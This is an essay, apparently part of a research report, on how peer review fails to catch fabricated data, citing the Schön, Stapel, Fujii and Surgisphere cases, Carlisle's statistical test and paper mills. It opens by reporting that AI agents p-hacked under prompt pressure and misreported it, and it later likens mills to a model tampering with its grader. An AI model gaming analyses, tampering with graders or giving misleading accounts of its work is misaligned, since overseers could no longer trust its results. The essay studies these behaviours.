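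In all these experiments the pressure came from a prompt, and none of them trained a model on experts' verdicts. They show that current agents can p-hack and that an agent's own account is a poor guide to whether it did. On the same immigration question, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search. Gunsilius and colleagues reran it on parts of the data and found that it still chose its reported analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant as when it was not.

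## Fabricated data and reviewers' trust in reported observations

An author who invents data can report any result, whereas a researcher who p-hacks still has to find a significant result somewhere in real data. The Grievance Studies hoaxers invented data in a handful of papers, but some scientists have published invented data for more than a decade in journals whose reviewers were leading specialists.

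### Why reviewers assume the observations are real

A reviewer who doubts that 60 patients took part in a trial would have to inspect hospital records to check, and one who doubts a physics experiment may need the same equipment and months of practice to repeat it. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) quotes Donald Levy, then editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, arguing that referees have to assume good faith because a paper is nearly impossible to evaluate once you admit it might be fraudulent.

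Honest authors greatly outnumber dishonest ones. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) cites an analysis of 18 surveys in which 1.9% of researchers admitted to modifying, falsifying or fabricating data. Suppose 2% of manuscripts contain invented data, and a suspicious reviewer would accuse half of the dishonest authors and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 manuscripts, the reviewer would rightly accuse 10 authors and wrongly accuse 49. Trust is therefore a sensible default, but it means review does little to stop an author who lies about what happened in the laboratory.

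### Schön's repeated graphs

Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön and his colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent, reported turning organic materials into lasers, single-molecule transistors and superconductors, which carry current without resistance. The results excited physicists around the world. Other groups tried and failed to reproduce them, but couldn't tell whether the results were false or the technique was just very hard to master.

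In spring 2002, physicists inside and outside Bell Labs pointed out that graphs in different papers by Schön looked suspiciously alike. Managers had heard of problems with his work the previous autumn but had attributed them to sloppiness. In September, a committee that had examined 24 allegations found misconduct in 16.

Anyone who compared the papers could see the repeated graphs, but a reviewer with one manuscript had no particular reason to do so. Other signs were much harder to see. One graph showed the resistance of a plastic at four densities of electric charge. The committee used plotting data left in an early draft to find that two of the four curves were the same numbers multiplied by 3.96, apart from a single point. In another paper, the committee enlarged one of 20 small curves and saw that the material became superconducting far more abruptly than such a thin layer should. Schön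 had replaced part of the curve with a formula. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told the committee. Paul McEuen, one of the physicists who raised the alarm, had found repeated curves but had no idea that Schön had also fabricated data.

Even people with far more access than a reviewer found the work hard to check. Schön made most of the measurements himself, and the machine that applied a crucial layer to his devices was in Germany. He had deleted his original data files, and no working devices remained. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct and said it couldn't judge whether any of the effects he reported were real.

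### Stapel's impossible statistics

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, left much more evidence in his papers. Three universities where he had worked investigated him and reported their findings jointly in *Falende wetenschap* (Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, 2012). Of his 137 publications, 55 were fraudulent and 10 more showed serious evidence of fraud, according to a letter by Levelt (2013), who chaired the Tilburg committee.

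Stapel often planned a study with a colleague, down to the questionnaires and the number of participants. Then, instead of running it, he made up a dataset in which most of the predictions came true. At other times he altered real data that an assistant had collected, or offered colleagues a dataset he said he'd had for years.

In several of his papers, the experimental condition explained 85% or even 95% of the variation in participants' scores, compared with an average of 22% in two leading journals where he often published. One paper gave averages identical to four decimal places for supposedly independent repetitions of the same condition. Another reported t-values such as 0.90 as significant at the 5% level, which requires a t-value of about 2.

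A reviewer could have noticed all of this without seeing the data. The datasets contained other signs that reviewers couldn't have seen. Participants had supposedly filled in questionnaires by hand without skipping any questions, and when the investigators sorted participants by score, they found numbers that Stapel had copied from one experiment to another.

The committees found it almost inconceivable that expert reviewers at leading journals had missed so much. They also accused reviewers and editors of encouraging bad practice. Co-authors told the committees that reviewers had asked them to remove variables or conditions that didn't fit the paper's story. Reviewers had sometimes also requested pilot studies after the main experiment, they said, and the authors then presented these as if they had come first. The co-authors had a motive to shift some of the blame to reviewers, but their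 account fits the preference for significant results that economists showed in experiments.

*The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, an opinion piece in Univers, objects that the committees judged with hindsight, knowing that most of the work was fraudulent, whereas the reviewers were reading a star researcher with an unblemished reputation. That difference probably explains much of what the reviewers missed, given how much Vernon Smith's name swayed reviewers of a finance paper. But nobody needs hindsight to see that 0.90 is too small. Two professors had also remarked before the scandal that Stapel's data were too good to be true, and nothing came of it. Ewen Callaway reported in *Nature* that colleagues who used that phrase about Stapel's work meant it as a compliment.

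Some psychologists tried and failed to repeat Stapel's experiments, but they assumed they lacked his skill, and they couldn't publish the failures. Three young researchers in his own department reported him in August 2011, after watching him for months. The committees found evidence of fraud in papers dating back to 1996.

### Fujii's identical trials

Many papers by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii described small randomised trials of drugs against nausea and vomiting after surgery. A reviewer who read only one might have seen nothing wrong, but the papers were suspiciously similar to one another. In *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting*, a sarcastic letter to *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, Kranke, Apfel and colleagues (2000) called his data "incredibly nice". They had compared 21 of his trials of one drug, granisetron, and found that the numbers of patients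 with headaches were too similar to be due to chance.

The journal printed a reply from Fujii and then published 11 more of his papers, according to Nautilus' *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught*. *The Fujii story*, an editorial by Tramèr (2013), reports that most anaesthesia journals then quietly stopped accepting Fujii's work. The experts who wrote international guidelines on nausea after surgery, Tramèr among them, left out his trials without giving a reason, and nobody asked why.

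Fujii published much less after that, so the unofficial ban did some good, but it also moved part of his fraud outside anaesthesia. Of his articles that were later retracted, anaesthesia journals published almost all of those from before 2000 but only about a third of those from after 2005. The rest appeared in journals of gynaecology, surgery and other fields, whose reviewers had probably never heard of the doubts about him.

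In 2011 Fujii submitted a paper to the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia*, whose editors found some of the data implausible and wrote to his department. His university dismissed him in February 2012. *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers* (Dyer, 2012) reports that an inquiry by Japanese anaesthetists found 172 faked papers, dating from 1993 to 2011. Fujii's is the only one of these cases in which editors assessing a submission helped to expose the fraud, and they did so 11 years after the first public warning.

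### Testing whether two groups are too alike

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist with no special expertise in statistics, produced the most damaging analysis of Fujii's trials. He had written to the journal *Anaesthesia* to complain that Fujii's work still distorted the evidence, and its editor challenged him to analyse the trials. Carlisle had included Fujii's trials in his own 2006 review.

His method uses the table of patients' characteristics, such as age and weight, that appears in most reports of randomised trials. Chance decides which patients go into which group, so it also determines how much the groups should differ before treatment starts. People who invent a trial tend to make the groups too similar, because they underestimate chance. With made-up numbers, the calculation goes like this for a trial with 50 patients in each group, whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years:

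1. The standard error of the difference between the two average ages is 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 years. Random assignment should therefore produce a difference of more than 2 years about a third of the time.
2. The paper reports average ages of 52.1 and 52.3. The difference of 0.2 years is a tenth of the standard error, and chance produces a difference that small about 8% of the time.
3. The analyst repeats this for other characteristics and other trials. In honest research the resulting percentages should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, so only about one in 12 should be below 8%.
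4. If the same author has published ten separate trials and the groups are this close in age in every one, the probability is 0.08¹⁰, or about 1 in 90 billion.

No reviewer would think twice about average ages of 52.1 and 52.3. The evidence comes from the accumulation.

Rounding complicates the calculation. If the paper gives ages in whole years, two groups of this size with genuine data will show the same average about a fifth of the time, but a formula that treats the difference as exactly zero makes this look impossible. Carlisle's original formula was wrong, and even a corrected version was inaccurate when papers gave imprecise averages, so in 2015 he and his co-authors simulated the trials on a computer. The table shows how many of 158 Fujii trials had baseline data less probable than each threshold.

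| Probability below | Trials expected by chance | Original formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 117 | 102 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 86 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 0.16 | 56 | 30 |
| 0.001% | 0.0016 | 24 | 12 |

The correction halved the number of the most extreme trials, but the conclusion about Fujii survived easily.

The method is much less decisive about a single trial. In 2017 Carlisle applied it to 5,087 trials, looking for groups that were either too alike or too different. He used a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 (Retraction Watch, 2017), which flagged 82 of the 5,015 trials that no journal had retracted. Chance should have produced about one at most. Some of the 82 may be fraudulent, but others may have innocent explanations. Height and weight are correlated, so they aren't independent evidence, and some researchers deliberately balance their groups. An author who labels standard errors as standard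 deviations makes ordinary differences look impossibly large. The cutoff flagged only 8 of the 72 trials that journals had already retracted, and 7 of those were Fujii's.

### Surgisphere's unseen database

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 patients with COVID-19 from 671 hospitals on six continents. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, co-wrote the study. The study reported that about 18% of patients who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 9% of those who took neither it nor a related drug. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial.

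Readers found problems almost at once. In an open letter organised by the statistician James Watson, more than a hundred researchers pointed out that patients on different continents were remarkably similar in their other illnesses and habits, that the doses seemed too high, and that the paper didn't name any hospitals. *The Guardian* noticed that the paper reported 73 deaths in Australia by a date when the official total was 67. Surgisphere said it had mistakenly assigned an Asian hospital to Australia.

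A reviewer could have found most of this by reading the paper or comparing it with public statistics, but nobody could tell from the paper whether the database held what the company claimed. When the other three authors commissioned an independent audit, Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. The three authors retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication. No outsider has established what data the company had, so this case is less certain than the other three cases. *The Lancet* has since required more than one author to have accessed and verified the data.

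The exposure was probably so quick because thousands of people cared about the answer and some of the numbers could be checked against official figures. There are no comparable national figures for headaches after granisetron.

### Copied images

These four cases can't show how often reviewers miss visible signs of bad data. Bik and colleagues give a better idea for one such sign, copied images. They checked 20,621 papers from 40 journals, concentrating on papers with Western blots, which are pictures of dark bands that show whether a sample contains a particular protein. Of these papers, 782 (3.8%) used the same image, or part of it, for different experiments.

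Some of these duplications were surely accidents. In 29% of the 782 papers, the authors had only used the same image twice, an easy mistake when putting a figure together. In the rest, somebody had shifted, rotated, reversed or altered the copy, which is harder to do by accident. The researchers found all of the duplications by eye.

Reviewers had let all 782 papers through, although they could see both copies of each image. But the survey covers only published papers, so it doesn't show how many copied images reviewers caught. Someone looking only for copies will also find more of them than someone trying to follow an argument about proteins, much as early-career researchers caught more omissions when a checklist showed them where to look.

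Staff at the *Journal of Cell Biology* inspect images before publication, and only 0.3% of its papers in Bik and colleagues' survey had copied images, compared with 12.4% at the worst journal. Inspection may not explain the whole difference, because journals with higher impact factors generally had fewer copies. Bik and colleagues also warn that authors with bad images may avoid journals that check. Rates also vary by field. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found problems in 40% of papers on one type of bleeding around the brain.

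Software can now do some of the searching for duplicated images. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes how a publisher of microbiology journals adopted one such tool, and mentions AI-generated figures as a growing concern. A newly generated blot isn't a copy of anything, so a search for duplicates won't find it.

### Is detecting fraud a reviewer's job?

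Many editors don't expect peer review to catch fabricated data. Levy said no when asked whether referees should have caught Schön, and Steve Yentis, the editor who challenged Carlisle, told Nautilus that detecting fraud isn't one of peer review's strengths. Horbach and Halffman (2018), however, cite claims that peer review assures readers that science is trustworthy, which other scholars dismiss as a myth.

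The editors' defence works well for Schön's multiplied curve and for any single trial by Fujii, because only a suspicious reader with extra material could have found the problem. It works badly for Stapel, because an ordinary review includes checking whether reported results are significant, and a t-value of 0.90 isn't, whether the author made it up or mistyped it. Even a reviewer who trusted Stapel completely should have asked how one experimental condition could explain 95% of the variation in people's answers.

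A grader who reads only an AI agent's report of an experiment has to trust it, as a peer reviewer has to trust the observations reported in a paper, unless the developer also supplies the agent's log. Journals can ask for raw data, but an author can invent that too.

### Did the fabricated results match what reviewers expected?

An author who fabricates data can report any result, so we might expect them to report one that reviewers already believe. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, wondered why anyone would risk faking spectacular results unless they believed the effect was real and hoped to get credit when someone else confirmed it.

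Stapel's fabrications fit this idea best, since his hypotheses were almost always confirmed. His doctoral students at Tilburg provide something close to a comparison group, because they used fabricated data he gave them and also ran their own studies. The fabricated data did better than the students' own studies, which never led to publications because the findings were considerably less interesting. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees don't say whether journals rejected the real studies or the students never submitted them.

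Fujii's results, by contrast, differed greatly from other researchers'. In Retraction Watch's *Major fraud probe of Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii may challenge retraction record* (2012), Christian Apfel, who co-wrote the "incredibly nice" letter, points out that the recommended dose of granisetron was 1 mg. Fujii reported that this dose didn't work but that 3 mg worked remarkably well. Carlisle calculated in *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting* (2012) that granisetron reduced the risk of nausea by 60% in Fujii's trials and by 36% in other people's. Results also varied much less between Fujii's trials than between other researchers' trials.

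Schön's claims were surprising too, and some of his details contradicted the physics. In one unpublished paper, the voltages at which his insulating films broke down followed a bell curve almost perfectly, although physicists expected a different shape. Surgisphere's results are harder to classify. Many doctors already doubted hydroxychloroquine, and a large randomised trial soon confirmed that it didn't help hospital patients, but the trial found nothing close to the doubling of deaths in Surgisphere's results.

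The invented data in these papers didn't always support what reviewers already believed. It more consistently showed large, clear effects with little of the noise found in real measurements. Reviewers tend to like such results, but nobody seems to have tested whether they prefer invented data to real data for the same experiment. A journal could test this by sending out both versions, much as Mahoney sent out versions of a paper with opposite results.

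### Frauds that nobody has found

All four cases were caught, so they are probably unlike the fabrications that nobody has detected. Schön and Stapel were famous, so other scientists tried to repeat their work. Fujii published so many trials that other anaesthetists could compare them with one another. An author who invents one dull trial with a modest effect gives others little reason to check. The known cases therefore probably make fabrication seem more spectacular and easier to spot than it usually is.

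There may be many more papers with fabricated data than journals have retracted. Journals had retracted only 0.017% of the articles in PubMed by May 2016, according to Bik and colleagues, although about 2% of researchers in surveys admit to tampering with data. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of papers and the other a share of people, but the gap is very large. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024), assessors applied a long list of checks to 95 trials and had concerns about the authenticity of 32% of them. These concerns are far from proof of fabrication, and some of the checks were impractical or easy to misinterpret.

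Fabricators can also become more skilled. The committees that investigated Stapel noted that he had filled in his data naively and that more advanced methods would be harder to detect. They expected future fraudsters to use the simulation tools in standard statistical software. An author who uses a computer to draw both groups of patients at random will pass Carlisle's test, because the groups will differ by about as much as expected by chance.

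In 2012, Steven Shafer, as editor of *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, used Carlisle's method to identify a submission as fraudulent. He rejected it and implied the reason in his letters. He then learned that the authors had responded by sending the same paper to another journal with new numbers. He and the other journal's editor reported them to the head of their department. If Shafer hadn't heard about the second submission, the other journal's reviewers would have seen only the new numbers.

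## Paper mills: mass production and compromised editors

Stapel and Fujii published fabricated data under their own names, so each could publish only as much as one scientist plausibly could. A paper mill is a business that produces fraudulent papers or sells authorship of them, and it can spread these papers across thousands of customers. It also receives far more decisions from journals than any single author, so it has more chances to learn what they accept.

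### How the trade works

Many mills advertise openly on websites or the messaging app Telegram. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses in seven countries. The median price was $788 to be a paper's first author and $420 to be its fifth. Most advertisements didn't name a journal, but about two thirds mentioned Scopus, a large index of journals, because many employers credit only papers in indexed journals. Some mills sell authorships before writing the paper. According to *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), one Russian company offered 2,376 papers and wrote the manuscripts only after selling some of the authorships.

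Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, describe the likely buyers as academics, students and doctors who have to publish but lack the time, training or facilities to do research. They found 204 retracted cancer papers whose retraction notices mentioned a mill, a sale or undeclared outside help. All 204 came from China, and 186 had authors at hospitals. But a later study of conference papers that mills had advertised found authors in 55 countries.

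These customers need a publication on their record and gain little if anyone reads it. A striking result like Schön's would only invite scrutiny. Byrne and colleagues explain that studies of a single gene in cancer cells suit the mills well because there are about 40,000 human genes and many kinds of cancer to choose from, and the same few experiments apply to almost any combination. The datasets are small and easier to invent than to collect, whereas inventing data on the whole genome takes about as much work as measuring it. Reviewers probably have few expectations about what an obscure gene does, so an invented result is unlikely to surprise them.

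A study of more than 33,000 cancer articles found that suspect papers had unusually many citations but few readers, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026). Mills also sell citations, which would explain the mismatch.

### Fooling the reviewer or replacing the reviewer

Bishop (2026), in *Paper Mills*, distinguishes fakes convincing enough to pass normal review from papers that get in because a mill has paid an editor or installed its own. Some journals let authors suggest reviewers, so mills can also invent reviewers by supplying false names and contact details.

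We can learn about experts' blind spots only from the fakes that are convincing. If the editor works for the mill, the manuscript hardly has to persuade anyone, and the mill puts its effort into controlling the judge. A model in training would do something similar if it raised its reward by tampering with the grader.

It is often hard to tell from a published paper which of these happened. In 2017 the journal *Tumor Biology* retracted 106 papers because their peer review had been manipulated, and 98 of them were studies of one or a few human genes. Papers of this sort might have fooled honest reviewers, but the mills or authors behind them manipulated the review rather than risk rejection.

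### Sequences that matched the wrong gene

Jennifer Byrne, a cancer biologist in Australia, noticed a flurry of similar papers about a rare gene she was studying. The papers described experiments that silence a gene in cancer cells to see what changes. Researchers silence the gene with a short piece of RNA whose sequence matches it. They treat other cells with a control sequence that matches no human gene, so any difference between the two groups should be due to silencing the gene.

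In many of these papers, the printed sequences did not match the gene the authors named. Byrne and the computer scientist Cyril Labbé checked 48 very similar papers and found misidentified sequences in 38, according to *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications*. Some results were impossible because the authors used the same sequence both to silence a gene and as a control, yet reported different effects.

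Park, West and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, extended the search with a program that extracts sequences from a paper and looks them up in a genetic database. They then checked the program's warnings by hand.

| Papers screened | Number | With at least one wrong sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing one of 17 selected genes in cancer | 174 | 75 (43%) |
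| Studies of one short RNA, miR-145 | 50 | 31 (62%) |
| Studies of two chemotherapy drugs | 100 | 51 (51%) |
| Papers from the journals *Gene* and *Oncology Reports* | about 11,400 | 564 (about 5%) |

These percentages don't apply to gene research in general. The researchers chose the first three groups because they resembled papers already under suspicion, and the two journals because they had published such errors before.

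A wrong sequence doesn't prove that a mill wrote the paper, since an honest author can mistype a letter or copy a mistake from someone else. But 31 of the 75 faulty papers in the first group used almost the same "control", which would actually have silenced the gene TPD52L2. Honest laboratories might have copied it from one another, but a shared template would also explain it.

Reviewers passed these papers mainly because nobody can recognise a gene by reading its sequence. The authors print the gene's name beside the sequence, and a reviewer has no obvious reason to doubt it. Looking up the sequence is quick, but reviewers did not routinely do it, just as few checked whether a trial had switched its primary outcome. As with Fujii's trials, a reviewer who had only one manuscript also could not see how similar the papers were.

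Reviewers could have noticed one warning sign without any database. Byrne and colleagues note that suspect papers often justify a long series of experiments only by saying that nobody had studied this gene in this disease before. They think laboratory scientists should easily recognise this justification as implausible. But plenty of genuine papers have a thin rationale, so a reviewer who noticed it would probably have thought the paper was dull rather than fake.

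### Tortured phrases

*Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) catalogued bizarre substitutes for standard technical terms, including "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "profound neural organization" for deep neural network, and "haze figuring" for fog computing. The usual explanation is that authors, or mills, copied existing text and ran it through software that swaps words for synonyms, so that a plagiarism checker would not recognise it.

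The plagiarism checker had made copying riskier, so some authors made their text nonsensical. This got the papers past the software and should have made them much easier for a human expert to reject, but experts didn't reject them all. Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac report in *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings* that a screening program had listed 20,066 such papers, published from 2005 to 2024 by 344 publishers.

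Swart and colleagues found nonsensical text in 260 of 324 papers from an engineering conference held in January 2024, with an average of 11 tortured phrases in each. Reviewers who often read papers by authors working in a second language may have excused an odd phrase or two as poor English, but that can't explain how so many got through. Of the conference's 134 listed reviewers, 31 had written papers that readers had questioned on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research.

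Cabanac and colleagues found similar signs of weak review at *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal with the most tortured papers in their search. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, and many groups of ten or more papers had nearly identical dates of submission, revision and acceptance. It seems unlikely that competent reviewers read these papers closely and missed the problem. Tortured phrases are therefore much better evidence that authors adapt to automated checks than that experts have trouble recognizing nonsense.

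IEEE, the engineering society that published the conference's proceedings, had said that its measures caught almost all substandard papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023).

### Editors with unusual records

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for compromised editors at *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor responsible for each paper. The journal had published 276,956 papers since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. The researchers counted how many papers each of its 18,329 editors had accepted and how many of those the journal later retracted.

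They then calculated how likely each editor's record would be if retractions happened by chance, given each year's retraction rate. Suppose an editor accepted 100 papers in years from which the journal later retracted 0.25% of papers, about the overall rate. We would expect 0.25 retractions, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 166,000. With thousands of editors, a few will have many retractions by chance, so the researchers adjusted the threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged editors to about 5%.

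This test flagged 22 editors for retractions, and a similar test flagged 33 for papers that drew comments on PubPeer. The researchers then added people whose own submissions went to flagged editors unusually often, which brought the group to 45. These 45 people were 0.25% of the journal's editors and had handled 1.3% of its papers, but 30.2% of its retracted papers. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted.

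Between 2020 and 2023, a group of the 45 editors, spread across four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has since retracted more than half of the papers the group accepted, with nearly identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

These figures can't prove that anyone took a bribe. An editor might be careless, or work in a field that mills target heavily. The researchers could check for field differences only in cell biology, where their conclusions held. A journal that suspects an editor may also investigate that editor's papers more thoroughly, which would raise the editor's retraction count. But carelessness doesn't easily explain why editors kept sending their work to one another.

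People outside this group handled the other 70% or so of the retracted papers, so corrupt editors evidently don't account for everything that went wrong at the journal. But some of those papers contained honest mistakes, so we can't treat them all as frauds that deceived honest editors.

### Batches, brokers and Hindawi

Richardson and colleagues also mapped 2,213 papers that shared images with one another. Papers in the same cluster tended to appear in the same years and with the same publishers. This pattern fits a mill, or a broker working for one, that can get whole batches accepted at particular journals. We would expect the papers to be more scattered if a mill sent each one to whichever journal seemed easiest to fool.

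One business, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), publishes a list of journals where it guarantees publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus covered 39 of the journals on the 2020 list and later dropped 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. After Scopus dropped several of the journals, ARDA replaced them on its list with others. One journal that ARDA had listed, on HIV/AIDS care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts, and another, on special education, published one about detecting malicious software.

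The largest known clean-up was at Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley. GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research* reports that Wiley retracted more than 11,300 Hindawi papers and closed 19 badly affected journals. Richardson and colleagues applied their test to the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and questioned papers and flagged 53 editors for retractions, six of them at more than one journal.

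Special issues are easy to exploit. The Swiss magazine Horizons reports that journals invite outside academics to edit them, and that some of these guest editors have solicited papers from acquaintances, ignored the papers' quality and arranged favourable reviews.

### How large is the problem?

Richardson and colleagues compiled 32,786 suspected mill papers from other investigators' lists and compared their growth with that of retractions and of research as a whole. The last column shows how much each would grow if its rate held for ten years.

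| Type of paper | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | about 100-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | about 8-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | about 7-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | about 1.6-fold |

Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that the researchers could find in a large database. Investigators have been searching harder and with better tools, so some of the growth may be due to increased detection. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud could have been widespread all along.

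Estimates of the total number of mill papers are much higher than the number individually identified. Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies makes detection software, estimated that mills produced up to 2% of the papers published in 2022. In *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, Abalkina and Kleiner cite an estimate of 400,000 mill papers in all. Such estimates usually rely on software that looks for features of known mill papers, so their accuracy depends on how often the software flags genuine papers.

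Figures for cancer research give a rough idea of how often that happens. Lagidze (2026), in *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research*, reports that the share of papers with signs of mill involvement rose from about 1 in 100 in the early 2000s to nearly 1 in 6 by 2022. The earliest suspected mill paper that a journal has retracted dates from 2004, so many of the papers flagged from those early years were probably false alarms. If the false-alarm rate stayed near 1%, most of the papers flagged in 2022 do have something wrong with them. But the rate may have risen, because genuine cancer papers have changed since the early 2000s and newer ones may look more like mill products.

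### Screening, and how mills respond

Publishers now try to catch mill papers before reviewers see them. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report from STM, an association of scientific publishers, describes software that checks email addresses, references, text and images, and looks for coordinated submissions. Staff then assess the manuscripts it flags. A shared system lets publishers see patterns across journals that no single reviewer could.

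Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) reported in January that this system was screening about 125,000 manuscripts a month and intercepting about 1,000, or 0.8%. In June, STM (2026) put the number screened at 200,000 but still reported about 1,000 interceptions. That might mean mills were avoiding the system or getting past it, but the June document still dates its data to September 2025, so STM may not have updated the second figure.

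Other publishers' counts are much higher. Wiley's own tool flags up to one in seven submissions, and the publisher Frontiers rejects about 40,000 manuscripts a year on integrity grounds, more than a quarter of what it receives. These figures cover different kinds of problems, and none measures how many mill papers get past screening.

Advertisements make it possible to count some of the paper-mill papers that get published. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) matched more than 4,000 offers of authorship on social media with 1,720 papers in IEEE conference proceedings. These made up 23.5% of the papers at one conference. By August the count had passed 2,000, nearly half of the titles advertised, and IEEE had retracted 66 papers, according to *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* (2026). The share published may be higher, because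 mills often change a paper's title or venue after advertising it.

Mills respond to being watched. When a Russian mill noticed that researchers were monitoring its website, it added 17,763 fake listings with titles based on other people's published papers. Anyone who trusted the list could have accused thousands of innocent authors. The researchers spotted the fakes because the listed price was zero and the purchase button didn't work.

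There is less direct evidence about how mills respond to manuscript screening. Byrne and colleagues cite some evidence that mills switch topics and templates once investigators recognise the old ones. They also warn that asking for a few more details may just produce more convincing fakes, and that flagging wrong sequences could push mills towards topics with nothing comparable to check. Publishers keep the details of their screening confidential for this reason. Nobody seems to have followed the same mill before and after a publisher introduced a new tool, so it is hard to tell whether mills change in response to screening or because their customers want something different.

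A recent surge of papers would fit such a response. A publisher interviewed for *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* suddenly received many quickly written papers based on a type of public dataset, including low-quality ones with suspected integrity problems. It began rejecting these papers before review if they didn't meet new validation standards. The report doesn't say who wrote them, and some authors may have been honest researchers in a hurry. But a paper that uses real public data has no invented measurements for a fraud check to find, and its author can still p-hack.

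## What reviewers find when they see more than the finished paper

Reviewers may pass bad work because they lack the skill to recognise it, or because the evidence against it isn't in the manuscript. Hiring better reviewers would help only if skill is the problem. The cleanest test would be to randomly assign reviewers to receive either the paper alone or the paper with its data. No journal seems to have run that test, but a few editors have recorded what they found when they asked for more than the paper.

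### Patient records at *Anaesthesia*

Carlisle (2020), *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, comes closest to a comparison. Carlisle, the anaesthetist who had analysed Fujii's trials, was by then an editor at the journal, and he examined all 526 randomised trials it received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he had a spreadsheet with every measurement for every patient. For the rest he had the manuscript and whatever else he could find, such as registered protocols and the authors' earlier papers. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough to justify retraction.

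| | With patient records | Without patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| "Zombie" trials | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The typical spreadsheet had about 4,600 cells, while a paper usually gives averages for about five patient characteristics. Carlisle coloured repeated values, looked for runs of numbers that recurred further down a column, counted how often each final digit appeared, and recalculated the paper's statistics.

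The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the benefit of the records, because Carlisle did not choose at random which authors to ask for them. Until March 2019 he asked only when a trial looked suspicious, which happened with 16 of 314. The journal then began routinely requesting records from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, and he obtained them for 137 of the next 212 trials. Comparing the two periods is fairer. Carlisle found false data in 4% of all trials before the change and 29% after it. If the earlier trials were as bad as the later ones, he missed false data in roughly 78 of them, although he was looking for it and had invented one of the best tests for it.

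That test would not have helped much, because 61 of the 73 trials with false data had unremarkable baseline figures. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) examined 209 trials from the later period more closely and found that the journal had patient records for all 35 of those with fatal problems. Had such trials been equally common among the 71 without records, there would have been about 18 more. Careful appraisal of the methods section evidently does not pick out invented patients. Using a standard tool for judging a trial's methods, they rated 34% of the fatally flawed trials as being at high risk of bias, compared with 44% of trials with milder problems.

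Carlisle knew which country each trial came from, so his judgements were not blind, and he admits that he was more willing to condemn authors who had submitted a bad trial before. He also counted incorrect calculations as "false data", and some of those were surely honest mistakes. None of this seems enough to explain a sevenfold rise.

Skill still mattered once Carlisle had the records. In one trial, he didn't notice that sequences of numbers repeated until the authors had revised the paper four times. They said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another spreadsheet, with 536 rows, he found the copied segments only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. He didn't discover that three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight altered, until he opened the three files together while writing his article. Most reviewers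 would probably find less than he did, and few would spend hours on a spreadsheet for no pay.

### What happens when an editor asks for raw data

Asking authors for their data can change what they do before anyone examines it. As editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, Miyakawa handled 180 manuscripts in under three years (*No raw data, no science*, 2020). The results in 41 of them seemed "too beautiful to be true", for instance because the error bars were very short for such a small sample. He asked those authors for their raw data, including uncropped images, before he would send the paper to reviewers.

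Authors withdrew 21 manuscripts without supplying any data. Miyakawa rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. Nine of these came with partial data or none, and in seven cases the data didn't match the results in the paper. The remaining manuscript went out for review, and the journal published it.

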